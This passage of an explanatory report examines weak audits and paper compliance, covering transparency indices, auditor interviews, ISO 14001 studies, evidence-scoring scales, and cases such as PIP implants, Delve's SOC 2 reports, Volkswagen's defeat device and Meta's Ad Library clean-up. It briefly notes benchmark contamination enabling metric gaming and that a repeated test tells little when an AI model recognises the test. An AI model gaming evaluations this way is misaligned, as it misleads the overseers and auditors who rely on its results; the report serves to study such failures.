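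A low score on this checklist does not show that an evaluation was poor, because Staufer and colleagues scored only the reporting. A team that had no outside review and explained why would get full marks for that heading. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models averaged 1.11 and its Llama 3 model card averaged 0.78, although both came out in July 2024. Missing information does not show paper compliance either, since a company may have a good contract with its evaluators and never have thought of publishing it. One person who writes such reports told the researchers that writers omit details because they run out of time or believe that the technical description is enough.

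### Scoring companies on disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index applies a similar checklist to whole companies. Foundation models are large models that can be adapted to many uses. The index gives a developer one point for each of 100 disclosures, such as where it got its training data or who tested the model before release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

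| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers searched public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | All the companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies submitted reports; the researchers searched for the other six |

The criteria changed a great deal between the scores of 58 and 41. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of the others stricter. Under the old rules, a description of a model's abilities as vague as "text generation" was enough to help earn a point. Under the new ones, the company has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that the criteria changed, but still presents the drop as a steep loss of openness.

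The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points, some of which could reflect the missing report. But part of the overall decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025.

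The index measures disclosure, so a company can raise its score by publishing more information. A developer that reports very high energy use gets the same point as one that reports low use. In August 2025, Wan and colleagues began sending the companies their provisional scores and inviting responses. The companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, from about 31 to about 41, without any company having to change its model. A small part of the rise came from the researchers making their marking more consistent.

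The companies did become more transparent, so this isn't a flaw in a transparency index. It would be a flaw if a customer or regulator took a score of 95 to mean that the model was safe. Some indicators also require more than prose. To earn the points for reproducible evaluations, a company has to publish code and prompts that outsiders can run.

Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has already seen the questions can get a high score without being especially capable. Without this information, outsiders can't rule out metric gaming, whether deliberate or accidental, even when the company has published every result.

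### What auditors say about their work

Auditors can describe things that never reach a published report. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists working under New York's hiring law during its first months in force. The interviewees' most common practical difficulty was getting data. The vendor often holds the records that an employer needs for its audit. One auditor said they had to be aggressive with a vendor to get them, and two others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had been an obstacle. Some clients shared data sparingly at first and gave full access only after the first results showed a problem.

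An auditor who does get the data has wide discretion over what to include. One interviewee said that DCWP's guidance had almost nothing on sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results," but added that the firm would never do this. The retail chain, for example, interviewed 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.60. If the auditor left out 400 rejected women, every remaining row would be genuine, but the women's rate would rise to 120/600, or 0.20, the same as the men's, and the ratio would be 1.

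Other auditors told Groves and colleagues that people in the industry still inferred race and sex from applicants' names, which the rule forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is. If the client also assumed that half the people it selected were women, the impact ratio would be 1 regardless of how the tool treated women. Some employers had another internal department do the audit and considered it independent, contrary to the rule.

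The interviewees also described some benefits. One auditor said the audits had led clients to put everything about an AI system into a single document, which gave staff a shared language for discussing it. The paperwork made it easier for people outside the technical team to have a say.

These accounts don't show how common the practices are. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part. The sample includes none of the management consultancies that audit online platforms under European law, because they were not working under the New York law at the time. Seventeen interviews can establish that a practice exists, but a careful auditor may describe an easy way to cheat that nobody has used.

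For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. About three quarters of the auditors assessed accuracy and fairness on training or sample data, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. Just 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools.

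Access depended on the auditor's position. None of the auditors working inside a company said they lacked the data or technical access they needed, compared with 58% of those under contract and 50% of those with no contract. Each group had at most 16 members, so the difference between 58% and 50% means little. Across all auditors, 40% said they needed better access to the system's outputs or decisions, and 42% needed reports of harm after release. An auditor without either can check an organisation's documents and test results but cannot see what happened to the people affected.

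Auditors who find a problem often cannot get it fixed. In the survey, 65% said they needed a commitment from auditees to deal with problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. The second figure is easy to misread as a statement about 80% of audits. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that each auditor has done ten audits and that each audit has a 15% chance of ending with an ignored recommendation. The chance that an auditor has experienced this at least once is

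1 − 0.85^10 = 0.80.

The survey result would therefore be consistent with auditees ignoring recommendations in 15% of audits. If each auditor had done only one audit, the same result would mean that auditees ignored recommendations in 80% of audits. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also don't report asking how important the rejected changes were, and an auditee may sometimes have had a good reason to reject one.

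One explanation for the resistance is that learning about a system's problems creates legal risk. Several of the ten interviewees described lawyers who preferred not to investigate a system because a company that finds discrimination has to act on it. This gives companies a reason to favour an audit of their documents, which is unlikely to reveal anything a plaintiff could use.

The survey also shows why auditors' answers need checking. Nineteen of 46 auditors said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to documentation with evidence of having done so. Of those who answered a question about disclosure, 82% supported publishing at least some audit results or documentation, but only four of the 43 auditors who were asked for a link provided one to actual results. Client confidentiality could account for much of this. Even so, using the survey to estimate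 audit quality would mean relying on auditors' assertions, just as a weak audit relies on assertions from auditees.

For their more recent study, Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who gave a similar picture of frontier evaluations. Outside evaluators get access to private models only if the developer agrees, and people in the field judge evaluators mainly by reputation. Commercial deadlines limit how long an evaluator has to work, which is one reason to report the time taken. Policymakers usually read the results at a high level because they lack time or technical background. Other evaluators are therefore best placed to notice a missing detail, but they have no power to demand it.

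### Certified plants and pollution

Audits of an organisation's processes rest on the belief that good procedures lead to good behaviour. Environmental researchers have tested this with ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched in 1996. To be certified, a plant has to review its environmental practices, adopt a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems. It does not have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer rules. Critics have called such schemes greenwash for this reason.

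Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, compared more than 3,000 US plants that the Clean Air Act classifies as major sources of pollution. Certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. This is the strongest evidence here for process certification, because the researchers measured pollution itself and accounted for the plants' earlier emissions and legal records.

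Their companion paper, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, estimates the size of certification's effect on legal compliance rather than emissions. Its sample had 3,709 plants, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. The average plant was violating air pollution rules 11.4% of the time in 2000 and 2001. Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced this time by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months over the two years. The standard error was 3.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 14 points, so certification probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

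Plants choose whether to seek a certificate, and this self-selection can bias comparisons of certified and uncertified plants. A well-run plant might both seek a certificate and obey the law, so a simple comparison would credit the standard with the effects of good management. Nemati, Zheng and Hu point out in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* that heavy polluters may also seek certification, to reduce public pressure and avoid inspections. That would make the standard look less effective than it is.

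Potoski and Prakash tried to remove this bias in two steps. They first estimated each plant's probability of certification from its size, past compliance, inspections, emissions and surroundings. They then estimated

time out of compliance = a + b × (certified) + c × (selection correction) + other factors,

where b is the effect of certification, the 7.7-point reduction. The correction uses the first step to allow for hidden traits, such as a conscientious manager, that might influence both the decision to certify and the plant's compliance.

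Separating b from c is easier with a variable that affects whether a plant certifies but has no other effect on its compliance. Potoski and Prakash used emissions, arguing that US air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping, so a plant can emit a lot and still be legal. That is plausible but not certain, since a dirty plant might also have old equipment that breaks down and puts it in violation. They report that their result didn't depend on using emissions, but without emissions the method relies on an assumption about the distribution of the hidden traits, which nobody can check directly. A lottery in Gujarat made such assumptions unnecessary.

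Other studies disagree about ISO 14001. Nemati and colleagues cite four that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that its effect depends on how strict a country's own environmental rules are, which could explain why the same certificate appears to work in some countries and not in others. Management programmes also differ in their effects. In their 2005 review of earlier research, Potoski and Prakash cite a study of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which also required environmental management systems but did not appear to reduce members' emissions.

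### Certificates without implementation

Aravind and Christmann (2011) asked whether certified plants followed the standard in practice. Across the whole sample, certified and uncertified plants had about the same environmental performance. But certified plants that had implemented the standard thoroughly did better than uncertified ones, while those that had implemented it poorly did not. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes the poor implementers as firms that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their management systems. This closely resembles the symbolic compliance that Edelman found among employers.

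This result is compatible with Potoski and Prakash's because the average effect across certified plants depends on how many implement the standard thoroughly. Suppose thorough implementation cuts a plant's emissions by 20% and poor implementation has no effect. If the plants are of equal size and half implement the standard thoroughly, the average cut will be 10%. If only a fifth do, it will be 4%, which a study could easily miss.

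By the same arithmetic, outcome studies can't show how common paper compliance is. An average cut of 4% could mean that a fifth of the plants cut emissions by 20% and the rest made no cut, or that four fifths cut them by 5%. The average alone doesn't show whether most certificates are empty or most plants are making a modest effort.

Aravind and Christmann avoided that problem by separating thorough from poor implementers, but this brings self-selection back, because managers who choose to implement the standard thoroughly might have cut pollution anyway. The comparison gives an auditor a good reason to check implementation before trusting a certificate, but it is weaker evidence that forcing a reluctant plant to implement the standard would make it cleaner.

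### ISO/IEC 42001 and the search for a rate

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. As with ISO 14001, certification covers an organisation's management system rather than the behaviour of a particular product. None of the outcome studies above covers ISO/IEC 42001, and their results are too mixed to predict reliably how well it will work.

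A comparable study would need to follow certified and uncertified companies from before certification until some time afterward. This took years for ISO 14001. Potoski and Prakash compared compliance in 1995 and 1996 with compliance in 2000 and 2001, and published in 2005. They also had emissions reports and government compliance records for both certified and uncertified plants. Few companies report what their AI systems do to people in a form that would allow such a comparison. New York's impact ratios come closest, but they cover one use of AI, and few employers post them.

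Estimating how many certificates are empty would be simpler, because it doesn't require knowing what would have happened without the standard. Inspectors could choose certified companies at random and look for evidence, such as operational logs, that each company's procedures were running. With n companies, the 95% margin of error on the share that fail is at most about

1.96 × √(0.25/n),

which is ten percentage points when n is 96. About a hundred inspections would therefore be enough for a useful estimate, provided that every company let the inspectors in.

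Voluntary surveys rarely get that level of cooperation. Suppose 40 of 100 companies agree to be inspected, and ten of those (25%) turn out to have documents but no working procedures. If all 60 companies that refused had working procedures, the true rate would be 10%, and if none did, it would be 70%. Companies without working procedures have the most reason to refuse, so the 25% is more likely to be too low than too high. Inspecting more willing companies would not narrow the range much, so the inspectors would need the power to enter companies that refuse.

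## Case reports: systems and firms that passed while the facts were otherwise

Nobody has inspected a random sample of certified companies, but a few scandals have let outsiders compare what an auditor or regulator accepted with what was actually happening. None of the four cases here was an audit of an AI model's behaviour. Two come from older industries, breast implants and diesel cars, and courts and regulators have established most of the facts in those cases. The other two involve Delve, a compliance start-up with AI companies among its customers, and Meta's public library of advertisements. Most of the claims about Delve are still in dispute.

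### PIP's breast implants

An estimated 300,000 women received implants from the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To sell them in the European Union, PIP needed a CE mark, which required a certificate from a notified body, a government-authorised private certifier. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also reviewed the implants' design file. It specified an approved medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

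The Court of Justice of the European Union later reported that the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, had announced every visit in advance, and had never inspected the company's business records or ordered a test of the implants. PIP's founder told police that staff hid the evidence of the industrial gel before the inspectors came.

The file described an acceptable implant, but the shells were filled with something else, so reading the file more carefully would not have helped. A laboratory could have found the mismatch by opening an implant from the warehouse, and an accountant could have found it by checking the purchase invoices. Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory sells 100,000 implants a year, each holding 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes. If its invoices show 8 tonnes of the approved gel, the other 22 tonnes came from somewhere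 else.

The fraud came out because French surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants. In March 2010 the national regulator inspected the plant, found the unapproved gel and took the implants off the market. A British expert review in 2012 concluded that the implants ruptured about twice as often as other brands, but found no sign that the gel was toxic. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

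Courts then had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the switch. A German patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed it. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not generally require certifiers to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, but that a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all necessary steps to find out. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim because TÜV Rheinland had no such evidence. In a separate case in 2020, the same court held that a certifier could in principle be liable for harm to patients.

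A French commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court overturned that ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court set the appeal ruling aside in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent. The German and French courts applied the same EU rule, but they disagreed about what a careful certifier would have noticed, and their national negligence laws differed.

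Under the 2017 ruling, a certifier has to look harder only once it has suspicious evidence, and one that reads the client's own documents will rarely find any. The EU's current medical device regulation, adopted the same year, partly addresses this problem. It requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. For devices in the highest risk class, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material a manufacturer bought or made match the number of finished devices, which is the invoice calculation described above.

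### Delve's security reports

PIP's certifier visited the factory, whereas the central allegation about Delve is that the reports contained the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence.

Delve sells software that helps companies get through security audits. Its best-known product helps them get a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls. A "Type II" report covers whether those controls worked over several months. The audited company describes its own system and controls, and the auditor adds the tests and their results. Business customers often ask for such a report before they trust a supplier with data. Delve told Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries.

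In late December 2025, an anonymous sender told several hundred of those customers by email that an internal Delve spreadsheet, with links to their audit reports, had been open to the public, and that Delve was writing the auditors' findings. Some recipients compared what they knew and, in March 2026, published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a long pseudonymous post alleging that the company had invented evidence and relied on audit firms that signed whatever it sent them.

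Much of the argument rests on text searches of the leaked files. There were 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II.

| Text that DeepDelver searched for | Files with that text |
| --- | --- |
| A sentence about software that scans employees' devices | 493 of 494 |
| An ungrammatical sentence about security policies | 492 of 494 |
| Test result: no security incidents, so the auditor could not test the control | 259 of 259 |
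| Test result: no significant changes in key staff, so the auditor could not test the control | 259 of 259 |
| Test result: no customers left, so the auditor could not test the control | 259 of 259 |

News accounts often repeat the figure of 493 out of 494, which is the number of reports that shared a sentence, not the number that were identical.

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company describes itself as an automation platform and says, "Final reports and opinions are issued solely by independent, licensed auditors, not Delve." It says customers can choose their own auditor or take one from its network. It attributes the shared language to standard sets of controls and to templates that the auditors supply, and considers such overlap normal on compliance platforms. It also denies inventing evidence, saying that the board minutes and policies in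 its software are starting points that customers are responsible for reviewing and changing.

This explanation is reasonable for the first two rows. Hundreds of companies that adopt the same control may well describe it in the same words, and everyone who uses a template with a grammatical mistake will copy the mistake. The explanation is much weaker for the last three rows, which are supposed to record what an auditor found at each company.

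Even there, the rows differ in how suspicious they are. Suppose that 99% of companies get through a three-month period without a security incident worth reporting. The chance that all 259 do so is

0.99^259 = 0.07,

which is unlikely but possible, and DeepDelver accepts that it might have happened. Changes in key staff are more common. If 95% of companies had none during the period, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.95^259, or less than two in a million.

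But Delve's chief executive told customers, in an email that DeepDelver reproduced, that the leaked files were drafts. If the auditors later replaced the standard results with their own, the calculation shows only that Delve's template came with results already filled in. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors signed the template without changing it. Comparing the drafts with the final reports, and both with the auditors' working papers, would show whether they did.

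Delve itself says that customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors independently test the controls. An early draft is harmless if the results are blank, but DeepDelver found drafts that already contained tests, results and the auditor's overall conclusion for customers who hadn't yet supplied even a description of their company.

DeepDelver's account of being a customer is harder to check, because it comes from one side of a dispute. Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. After the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the entire $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the testers would have earned only $30 an hour. The customer says it received an automated scan instead. In Gujarat, too, a price below the cost of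 the work was an early sign that auditors weren't doing the work.

The customer also says that the software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, ten default risks and three invented security incidents. A public "trust page" listed the customer's security measures before the customer had done any work, and more than half of them never existed. When some employees missed their training and device checks, Delve allegedly marked them as complete. But DeepDelver admits that the customer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when the software repeated them to potential buyers.

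Delve's position changed somewhat over the following weeks. It first offered free re-audits and penetration tests while repeating that it did not fake evidence. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, it conceded that it had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". It said it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and had halted any automation that touched audit workflows. In the same statement, Delve blamed a cyberattack by someone who bought its service under false pretences, and described the posts as a mixture of fabrication, selective screenshots and data out of context.

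How the spreadsheet leaked has little bearing on whether the reports in it were sound. It could matter for the charge of selective quotation, but the text searches covered every SOC 2 report in the leak. *The Tech*, MIT's student newspaper, reported in April that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". *The Tech* (2026) also quotes the founders calling the affair a "coordinated smear campaign".

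The dispute had reached the courts by April 2026. One lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI, also names Delve and a software firm whose compliance Delve had handled. WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, reports in its blog post *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* that a class action against Delve was filed in a federal court in California on 21 April. A complaint contains only allegations, so neither lawsuit establishes that Delve did anything wrong.

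If the allegations are true, buyers could have exposed the problem simply by asking for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. According to DeepDelver, many large companies never opened the SOC 2 report, but some buyers did ask for those documents. The customer couldn't produce genuine ones, and it lost several deals while the reviews dragged on.

*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, advises companies to pick five to ten of their own controls at random and confirm that current evidence exists for each. A buyer could check a supplier's controls the same way. If half the listed controls are missing, five random checks will find a gap about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). If only a tenth are missing, five checks will find a gap 41% of the time and ten checks 65%.

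PIP is a proven case of paper compliance, and Delve is an alleged one. In both, the question is whether any real evidence supported the documents. Volkswagen's case is different because it did have such evidence, in the form of excellent test results.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before a manufacturer can sell a car in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency must certify that its engine meets emissions limits. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory tests, many of which the manufacturer runs itself. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's new diesels passed this test with low readings for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

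Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars monitored the steering wheel, speed, running time and air pressure to recognise when the car was undergoing a laboratory test. It then ran the emissions controls at full strength, so the test readings were genuine. On the road it turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About 480,000 cars in the United States had the software, and about 11 million worldwide.

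Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy during a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported nitrogen oxide emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit for a Volkswagen Jetta and 5 to 20 times for a Passat. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the greater demands of road driving compared with laboratory tests did not fully explain the excess.

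Both Volkswagens had also passed the standard test at the California regulator's laboratory. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had invented readings, so a second measurement of the same chimney exposed them, whereas a second laboratory test of a Volkswagen only confirmed the first. Repeating a test is equally uninformative when an AI model recognises the test.

High emissions on the road did not prove cheating, and Volkswagen blamed them on technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested them again, still found high emissions, and pressed for an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report, when regulators had made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The university's engineers had the decisive measurement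 but could not have forced an answer themselves. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

Testing cars on the road makes the test harder to game, and the EU began requiring it for new models in September 2017. But traffic, weather and hills vary, and portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, so the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. A car emitting 15 times the limit would still fail, but one emitting twice the limit could pass. An auditor who moves from a controlled test to real use likewise gets a result that is harder to game but less exact.

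### Meta's Ad Library in Japan

Meta's Ad Library is a public database of Facebook and Instagram ads, searchable by keyword. Japanese regulators used it to look for scams, including investment frauds with fake celebrity endorsements. Their searches worked as an informal audit. If a search for a celebrity's name returned few scams, Meta would seem to have the problem under control.

Reuters reported in December 2025, citing internal company documents, that Meta had worked out how to do well on this test. According to Godinot and colleagues' summary, the company tracked the keywords and celebrity names regulators were using, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found. They add that this let Meta avoid both a crackdown and the cost of verifying advertisers systematically. The timing fits that reading, but regulators can have several reasons for not acting.

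Meta told Reuters that removing scams from the library was not misleading. The company argued that an advertisement deleted there also disappears from Facebook and Instagram, so fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams on the platform.

That is true of the advertisements Meta deleted. Whether it is true of scams in general depends on how many of them the regulators' searches could find. Suppose there are 10,000 scam advertisements and Meta deletes every one that the searches return:

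| Scams the searches return | Scams left after deletion | Fall that regulators see | Real fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 9,500 | 100% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 90% |

In the last row, Meta's reply would be good. In the first, the regulators would see a clean library while almost every scam kept running. Since their searches would return nothing in all three rows, they couldn't tell from the library which row applied.

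This metric gaming was milder than Volkswagen's, because each deletion benefited real users, while Volkswagen's software did nothing for drivers or pedestrians. But both companies knew what the auditor would measure and concentrated their effort there. Volkswagen's software changed how the car behaved during the test, and Meta cleaned up the part of its platform that regulators would sample.

Regulators could have caught the difference by changing their search terms without notice, but not by repeating the same searches more often. If the old terms returned nothing and new ones returned dozens of scams, regulators would have known that the clean result applied only to the old terms. They could also have checked a random sample of the advertisements shown to Japanese users, or compared the library with fraud reports to the police. All three checks use information that Meta could not predict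 or did not control.

### From exposed cases to a rate

A certifier can visit a factory eight times and miss what is in the product, and a car can pass an honestly run laboratory test and still break the law on the road. One such case is enough to refute a claim that this kind of failure doesn't happen, and its details also show how the failure happened.

These four cases are not enough to estimate how often this happens, because they don't indicate how likely such a case is to be exposed. The number of exposed cases is roughly the number of real cases multiplied by the chance of exposure. If that chance is 50%, four exposed cases would suggest about eight real ones. If it is 1%, they would suggest about 400. The four are also among the best known of their kind, not a random selection.

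The figure of 493 out of 494 in the Delve files covers only one supplier's draft reports, so it is not an industry-wide rate. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, such practices are probably not the norm among SOC 2 reports, though there is no way to tell how widespread they are.

The chance of exposure also varies by field. When PIP's implants ruptured inside patients, surgeons could compare the implants with other brands. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a car's exhaust on a public road. The Delve and Meta cases came out through internal documents. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects has nothing comparable to measure. A small number of known scandals in AI auditing would therefore be weak evidence that the audits work.

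Choosing checks by asking what would have caught a famous case has a similar problem. Searching reports for identical text worked well on the Delve files, and according to WeMoral's post, the American accounting profession's peer-review body has told reviewers to flag identical risk assessments and testing across clients. But Delve is right that honest firms share templates too. Suppose that nobody did the tests in 50 of 1,000 audits, and that all 50 reports contain copied text. If 40% of the other 950 reports also contain some, the search will flag 430 reports, and only 50 of them, or about 12%, will be from audits where nobody did the tests. A reviewer would still have to ask for the working papers behind all 430.

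## How an evidence-sufficiency check works

Instead of asking for evidence only when a report looks suspicious, an evidence-sufficiency check asks every auditee for it at the start.

In Saparning's licensing proposal, each policy lists the types of evidence an applicant must supply and the minimum quantity of each. Before scoring begins, software checks that every required type is present, that each file matches its registered hash and that the files are consistent with one another. If something is missing or invalid, the system either denies the application or passes it to a person. An applicant can't get a high score for auditability without real logs and must back any claim about bias with an empirical evaluation report.

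Companies can use simpler online checkers to find out what the EU's AI Act requires of them. According to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), these tools cover the rules on managing a system over its lifetime much less fully than the rules on classifying it, and many seem to stop where compliance starts to require a lot of evidence.

### What financial auditors count as enough

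Auditors of company accounts need evidence that is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant to the claim and comes from a reliable source.

The retail chain's rule that a recruiter must read every application scoring below 40 can illustrate both. Suppose an auditor wants to be 95% confident that recruiters skipped fewer than 5% of these applications. If they had skipped exactly 5%, a random sample of n applications would contain no skipped one with probability

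0.95^n.

This falls below 5% when n reaches 59. So if the auditor draws 59 applications at random and finds that a recruiter read every one, the evidence is sufficient. If the chain picks the 59, the auditor has the same amount of evidence, but it is no longer appropriate.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, apply accountants' terms for levels of assurance to AI developers. An audit report normally gives reasonable assurance, meaning the auditor has enough good evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely. Some standards also allow limited assurance, for instance when the auditor was limited to fewer procedures or only some of the evidence.

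Gomez and colleagues also separate a control's design, meaning whether it would work if everyone followed it, from its operation, meaning whether people did follow it throughout the period. The chain's rule might fail on design if a recruiter could satisfy it by opening an application for one second. A policy can help in assessing design but provides almost no evidence of operation, which has to be checked against records from many different days.

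In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) similarly rate the process a team followed separately from the outcome, each on a scale of 1 to 4. A team that has thought through every critical aspect of monitoring its AI system can earn a 3 for process, but it gets a 1 for outcome if it never set up any monitoring. Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that good processes cause good outcomes, which is a reason to keep the two ratings separate.

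### Scales from statement to proof

Several recent proposals rank evidence by kind, so that a company can't reach the top of the scale by writing more documents. Etoua's scale runs from E0, no evidence, through declared, implemented, tested, executed and verified compliance to E6, demonstrated compliance. For the chain's reading rule, a policy would be a declaration, and software that blocks a rejection until a recruiter has opened the application would be implementation. Trying to reject an unopened application and recording the result would be a test, and an operational log would show the rule being executed. Etoua also rates the quality of evidence within each level. A log that names the recruiter, the application and the time would presumably rate higher than one with only a daily total.

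The rubric for on-device AI in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* attaches scores to such a ranking. Each privacy control can earn from 0 to 3:

| Score | Minimum evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Positive evidence that the control is absent or contradicted |
| 1 | A policy or other assertion |
| 2 | A design for the specific feature, or settings an assessor can inspect |
| 3 | Validation with negative tests (attempts to make the control fail), known coverage and a repeat after changes |

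A company that has only a policy can score no higher than 1. A log template counts only as a design until someone supplies a log with real entries. Even a score of 2 doesn't require proof that the control has ever operated, so it doesn't mean "two-thirds safe".

Two Google researchers applied the rubric to the public documentation of four features from Apple, Google and Microsoft. Of the 20 ratings, eleven were 1, three were 2 and six were undetermined. None was 3, because the documents contained no validation results that matched the claims. In an earlier round, a colleague's separate ratings matched one researcher's on 19 of 20 items. This agreement is limited evidence of reliability because every feature had the same rating on three of the five dimensions, and the researchers make no claim about reliability from it.

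In *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Bhaladhare (2026) had a language model do the scoring. The audit agent asks about 30 controls, reads the files an organisation submits and proposes a score for each control, which a human assessor can change.

| Score | What the organisation can show |
| --- | --- |
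| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A verbal claim |
| 2 | A partial or one-off effort |
| 3 | A formal policy, consistently applied |
| 4 | The same, with measurements tracked over time |
| 5 | The same, with automated monitoring and a record of improvement |

The questions ask for named items, such as the chart that assigns responsibility for the system, so failing to produce one counts as a finding. The scale has a gap between 2 and 3. A 2 describes an organisation without a formal policy, and a 3 requires a formal policy that people consistently apply. A formal policy that nobody follows, the classic case of paper compliance, fits neither description, so the assessor has to decide how to score it.

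Bhaladhare tested the agent on three invented organisations with low, moderate and high maturity, which scored 23%, 33% and 71%. The percentage is the sum of the scores divided by the maximum of 150. An organisation that made a verbal claim for every control and proved none would get 30/150, or 20%, only 3 percentage points below the least mature organisation.

Two people also scored all 90 controls. They agreed with each other on 65 (72.2%), and the agent agreed with their consensus on 73 (81.1%). This suggests the agent could sort files about as well as people. But the organisations were fictional, so the test can't show whether controls with high scores are more likely to work.

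### The right item for each requirement

A scale can still reward volume if an assessor allows a thick folder of weak documents to make up for a missing test. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, rule this out. Their software decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as installing a new version of a program on a company's servers. It can allow the action, deny it or send it to a person for review. This is a check on single actions rather than an audit, but an auditor could use the same rule for evidence:

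a requirement is met only if, for every type of evidence it names, at least one accepted item has that type.

If a deployment requires an approved change record, ten emails about the change do nothing to meet that requirement. An item is acceptable only if it passes checks on its source, date, signature and consistency with other evidence. The software combines these checks into a score, which must exceed a threshold. The score affects only whether the item counts and can't authorise the action by itself.

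Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran the software on 60,000 artificial cases. It made the right decision in 98.9% of them and never allowed an action it should have stopped. When they removed the evidence rule, accuracy fell to 71.3%, and the software wrongly allowed the action in 29% of all cases. That drop is hard to interpret because the researchers used the same evidence rules to write the correct answers, so removing them from the software was bound to lower its accuracy.

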